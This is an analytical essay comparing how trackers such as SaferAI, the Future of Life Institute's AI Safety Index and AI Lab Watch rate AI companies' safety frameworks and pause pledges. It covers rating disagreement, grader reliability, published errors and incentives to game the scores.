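Stelling and colleagues noticed the reversal and attribute it to differences in the material each tracker assesses. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on working out how a model could cause harm and on monitoring models after release, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other trackers also count safety research and reports on particular models. The researchers conclude that the ratings complement each other.

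AI Lab Watch's numbers mostly support this explanation. Google led Meta there by about 16 points. Multiplying each category's gap by its weight attributes 7.6 of those points to risk assessment and 3.9 to safety research. Both categories give credit for work a company has already done, which a rating based only on frameworks does not.

But the trackers also rank Google and Meta in opposite orders when both look only at frameworks. In winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers used four indicators that match SaferAI's groups of criteria and gave Google's framework 2.45 and Meta's 1.62, a gap of nearly a whole letter grade.

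Different weights could explain a little of this disagreement. SaferAI puts Meta ahead in three of its four groups, but Google leads by 27% to 20% in risk treatment, which covers safeguards. If that group counted double, Google would lead overall by 21.6% to 21%, so a reviewer who cared most about safeguards could reasonably prefer Google. But such a small lead doesn't explain a gap of most of a letter grade, so the graders probably also read the same passages differently.

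### What research on corporate ratings found

Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement with far more data among agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. Many investors rely on these ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies and found that the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54.

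The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, so that they could see which subjects each agency covered and how it scored them. They then divided the disagreement among three causes:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. Agencies judged the same subject by different signs. One might rate labour practices by staff turnover, for example, and another by the number of court cases over labour disputes.
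- Scope accounted for 38%. Some agencies covered subjects, such as lobbying, that others left out.
- Weight accounted for only 6%. Agencies differed in how much importance they gave each subject.

If AI ratings behave the same way, agreeing on weights would bring the trackers' ratings only slightly closer together. Scope probably matters more for the trackers than for the ESG agencies, because AI Lab Watch's categories and SaferAI's criteria have so little in common. Weights still matter to a reader mainly interested in pausing, because it counts for so little in SaferAI's total.

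Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of 99%. Berg and colleagues point out that creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability that a borrower will default, whereas people disagree about what good ESG conduct is. In a summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome. A company that promises to pause at a threshold, then crosses it and carries on, has done something like defaulting, but AI trackers have almost no such cases to learn from, while lenders have records of thousands of defaults.

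Ratings can be useful even when they disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores contain a real signal despite the noise, especially about how the scores relate to stock returns. But conflicting ratings can weaken a company's incentive to improve. Meta could read in one scorecard that its framework is slightly better than Google's and in another that it is much worse, and its managers could not learn from either result which change would be worth making.

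### Shared evidence

Agreement between two trackers is more informative if they reached their views separately. The summer 2026 index borrowed indicators and evidence from SaferAI. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, to which the Future of Life Institute added newer papers and companies the list did not cover.

The trackers are connected in other ways. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for their finding that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in the company's draft framework. Robert Trager, who joined the index's panel in 2026, also works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published a rubric for grading frameworks. All the trackers also depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

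The institute's own reviewers do the scoring, so they don't just copy SaferAI's marks, and they judged Google and Meta differently. Separate scoring offers less protection against gaps in the evidence. If SaferAI's staff overlooked a clause, a reviewer who relied on the grading sheet would probably miss it too, and the two trackers would then agree because of the same omission.

As a hypothetical example, if two trackers were equally accurate and half of the variance in their errors came from evidence they share, averaging their scores would reduce that variance by a quarter. It would fall by half if their errors were unrelated. The two trackers together would therefore give about as much information as one and a third independent ones.

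The actual overlap is harder to estimate. In winter 2025, SaferAI's ranking correlated at 0.7 with the index's overall ranking and at 0.9 with its ranking for frameworks. The closer match could come from shared indicators or from both trackers grading the same subject. The institute could test which explanation is right by having someone collect the evidence on one or two companies from scratch, without seeing SaferAI's, and giving it to half the panel.

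### How precise the scores are

Inter-rater reliability measures how closely different graders agree when they score the same evidence. One common statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if graders agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers generally want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The six ESG agencies' ratings had an alpha of 0.55, which is below that minimum.

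None of the AI trackers appears to have published a figure for how often its graders agree. METR gives no grades, and AI Lab Watch had only one grader. SaferAI's reviewers started from existing scores. To measure agreement there, a second researcher could score a sample of the 780 entries without seeing the first scores.

The Future of Life Institute could more easily publish the spread of its grades, since it already has separate grades from several reviewers. Leaving out names would keep individual grades confidential, which is a reasonable way to protect volunteers. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, suggest documenting the variance in grades, the reasons and the main uncertainties for each criterion. They would also prefer a survey to have more than 20 participants, compared with the seven on the institute's summer 2026 panel, although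 they accept that there may not be enough experts with the time.

Graders elsewhere have had the same problem. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), in which a panel scored business software, recommends reporting agreement between raters but could not do so itself because each rater's scores were not kept.

The institute's written findings occasionally record disagreement among reviewers. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Both observations are accurate, but they could lead to different grades.

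A rough calculation shows how much such differences could matter. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two steps on the scale, such as from a C to a B-. If their errors are independent, the standard error is 0.7 ÷ √5 = 0.31 for a domain and 0.31 ÷ √6 = 0.13 for the average of six domains. Two companies' averages would then need to differ by about 0.36 for the gap to clearly exceed the noise. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in summer 2026 was 0.38, just above that threshold.

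OpenAI's overall score fell by only 0.03, which moved it from a C+ to a C. If three reviewers graded each domain, the minimum in the winter edition, one reviewer raising one grade by 0.3 would have added 0.3 ÷ 3 ÷ 6 = 0.017 to the overall score. Two such changes would have kept OpenAI at a C+.

SaferAI's totals are no more exact. An average criterion is worth about 1.5 points, so changing one score from 25% to 50% moves the total by about 0.4 points. Changing about three of the 65 scores by that much would be enough to eliminate Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, or Meta's one-point lead over Google.

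Scores can also agree with each other without being accurate if a grader's general impression of a company influences all of them. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Berg and colleagues found that it explained 15% of the variation in the ESG agencies' category scores. SaferAI's scores vary too much within companies for the halo effect to explain them fully. Microsoft scored 7% for identifying risks and 28% for treating them, while xAI scored 22% and 5%. Hiding the companies' names from graders would be a better test, although a phrase such as "Responsible Scaling Officer" would still identify Anthropic.

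### Slips in the published documents

Both of the trackers that still publish grades have made small errors that anyone can check:

| Document | One passage | Another passage |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 report | OpenAI's overall grade is a C | OpenAI's overall grade is a C+, with the same score of 2.28 |
| Same report | The highest grade for existential safety is a D+ | No company exceeds a C- for existential safety |
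| Same report | The index covers nine companies | It covers eight companies, followed by nine names |
| Stelling and colleagues | Anthropic scores 34% and Meta 21% | Anthropic scores 35% and Meta 22% |
| Same paper | OpenAI leads on risk analysis and evaluation with 28%, and Meta has 27% | Meta leads with 30%, and OpenAI has 25% |

Under the Future of Life Institute's scale, OpenAI's C is correct. The sentence about existential safety is true, but it suggests that some company reached a C-, and none did. The index's web page also describes the scale differently, listing only whole letters even though the institute's grades include pluses and minuses.

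The second set of figures in SaferAI's paper probably comes from an earlier round of scoring, since 35% and 22% match the July 2025 ratings. The discrepancy over risk analysis matters more than the others because that group contains the criterion on halting development. A reader could cite the paper to name either OpenAI or Meta as the leader.

Slips like these are common in long documents. Even the rubric by Alaga and colleagues has a table that defines "clarity" and "comprehensiveness" in the same words. None of the errors changes which companies are broadly ahead, but some are as large as the differences that decide a company's rank or letter grade, which is another reason to ignore a gap of a point or two.

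### Four meanings of credibility

A perfectly consistent score could still measure the wrong thing. When people ask whether a pledge to pause is credible, they may be asking about any of four things:

| Meaning | What it would show about a pledge | What the trackers cover |
|---|---|---|
| Strong wording | The text requires the company to stop | SaferAI grades it, METR quotes it, and the index includes it in the grade for frameworks |
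| Transparency | Outsiders can see the evidence and the reasons for a decision | The index and AI Lab Watch grade information sharing, and SaferAI grades promises to disclose |
| Adherence | The company does what it wrote | The index checks some other promises, and METR examines parts of it in separate reviews |
| Willingness to bear the cost | The company would stop even if it lost customers or its lead | No tracker grades this |

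The trackers are most reliable when rating wording and transparency, which they can study from outside. But a company can score well on both without pausing. It might promise to pause, publish every test result, and then announce that it will continue.

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute examined both the companies' whistleblowing policies and their records. Reviewers found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. They thought Meta's policy was of reasonable quality, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Some of the evidence on these companies consists of allegations, and whistleblowing is a different matter from pausing, but the mismatches are still a good reason not to infer a company's conduct from its written policy.

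Adherence to a promise is strong evidence of a company's willingness to make sacrifices only when the promise was hard to keep. Suppose that half of all companies would stop development in an emergency and half would not. If 95% of the first group and 90% of the second publish their safety reports on time, a punctual report raises the chance that a company belongs to the first group from 50% to only 51%. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second would delay a profitable model because of a safety problem, one such delay would raise that chance from 50% to 86%.

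These numbers are invented, but they show why a long record of keeping easy promises is weak evidence about whether a company would pause. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are more informative because it lost training time by stopping. A tracker could record decisions about whether to stop when stopping would set a company back, including cases in which the company had a reason to stop and went ahead.

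### The 2024 rubric as an outside standard

The rubric by Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI separates several of these questions. It has seven criteria, each with grades from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. The criteria fall into three categories:

- Effectiveness covers whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty.
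- Adherence covers how difficult the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the people responsible have enough resources and independence.
- Assurance covers whether outsiders can understand the commitments, and whether independent experts review the framework and audit how the company implements it.

The rubric's first criterion under effectiveness is called "credibility," but a framework could get an A for it even if nobody expected the company to follow the framework.

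Nine of the 21 indicators concern adherence. They include whether staff have incentives to comply, whether someone monitors them, and whether the product team can interfere. These nine address whether a company will keep its word much more directly than most of SaferAI's criteria do. But no indicator directly covers how much money or market position the company would lose by complying, or whether a rival's progress would change its mind.

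Adherence can also conflict with effectiveness. A promise to stop training for as long as necessary is hard to keep, so it may get a poor grade for feasibility. Replacing it with a promise to write a report would improve that grade but make the framework less effective. Separate grades show this trade-off, which a single overall grade could hide.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because, they say, a framework that failed both effectiveness criteria would not deserve praise even if it got an A on everything else. If graders do want a total, the researchers suggest multiplying the scores for the three categories instead of adding them. For example, suppose one framework scores 0.1 for effectiveness and 0.9 for each of the other two categories, while another scores 0.5 in all three. Averaging puts the first ahead, by 0.63 to 0.50, but multiplying puts the second ahead,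 by 0.125 to 0.081. Their formula also gives each category a weight, but the weights would not affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's total by the same amount. To make effectiveness count more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power, for example by squaring it.

Applying the rubric to OpenAI's promise to halt at its Critical threshold for self-improvement would show details that a total score hides. The promise uses the clear word "halt" but also the unclear word "superhuman". It may be feasible, since OpenAI has stopped large training runs before. OpenAI's advisory group has little independence because the company's leaders can overrule it. An outside expert would still have to judge whether a fivefold speed-up is a sensible place to stop.

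The rubric has problems of its own. The researchers expect graders to differ over abstract ideas such as robustness, and to find the middle grades hard to tell apart. They offer three ways of applying it:

- In a survey, experts grade each framework separately. The AI Safety Index works much like this.
- In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, read anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them, and then grade again. This would show how much they disagreed at first, but people may defer to a well-known colleague.
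- In an audit, the graders see confidential documents and interview staff. METR's work inside Anthropic comes closest.

The researchers consider audits particularly useful for all three adherence criteria. But an audit depends on the company's cooperation, so the companies that most need one may be the least likely to allow it. Stelling and colleagues describe the rubric as a proposal that its creators did not apply, so there are no results to compare with the trackers' grades.

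### What the scoring rewards

Companies read their grades, and some will write their commitments to score well. SaferAI makes this easy by publishing suggestions for improving each of its 780 scores. The suggestions are as useful to a company that only wants a higher score as to one that wants to manage risks better. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

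A company could, for instance, get full marks on SaferAI's criterion by writing a perfect commitment to halt and attaching it to a threshold it never expects to reach. Berg and colleagues describe the same danger in ESG ratings, where chief executives might "hit the target" but "miss the point". They argued in 2023 against standardising those ratings, partly because companies could manipulate a fixed measure. A company will find it harder to please several trackers with different methods than to please one, so the overlap between SaferAI and the index also makes their ratings easier to manipulate.

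A promise that a company makes for show could still lead to a fine under California's law, and the company's staff and customers may also hold it to what it wrote.

Scoring the text can put a candid company at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies have privately decided not to stop while their rivals continue. One leaves its old pledge in place, and the other deletes the pledge and explains why. SaferAI's criterion on halting would give the first company the higher mark, even though readers would know less about what it will do. Stelling and colleagues recognise the value of an explanation, and contrast Anthropic's extensive public reasoning for its new policy with changes Google and xAI made without clear justification. But their transparency criteria cover reporting risks, describing governance and sharing information, not explaining why a promise was withdrawn.

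The trackers are still right to lower the mark for the promise itself, because a written pledge puts some pressure even on a company that would rather break it, and dropping the pledge removes that pressure. A fair scorecard would lower the grade for wording and give separate credit for the explanation. Anthropic's overall framework grade rose in the summer 2026 index, and readers could not tell from that letter grade how the reviewers had weighed the wording and the explanation.

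Practices that companies don't disclose are harder to rate. SaferAI gives OpenAI 0% for internal audit because OpenAI's framework does not mention one, though OpenAI may still have one. The Future of Life Institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It tries to choose indicators on which companies disclose enough to be compared, so it does not assess their spending on protecting model weights, which they rarely reveal. This avoids penalizing companies for keeping security details secret, but it also leaves out protection that a company would need if it wanted to pause without losing its lead through theft.

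The index's reviewers are also inconsistent in grading companies that have no safety framework. In summer 2026, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba had none. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for frameworks, but Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, partly because they had dedicated safety teams. xAI, which had published a framework, got a D, only one step higher than Z.ai and Alibaba.
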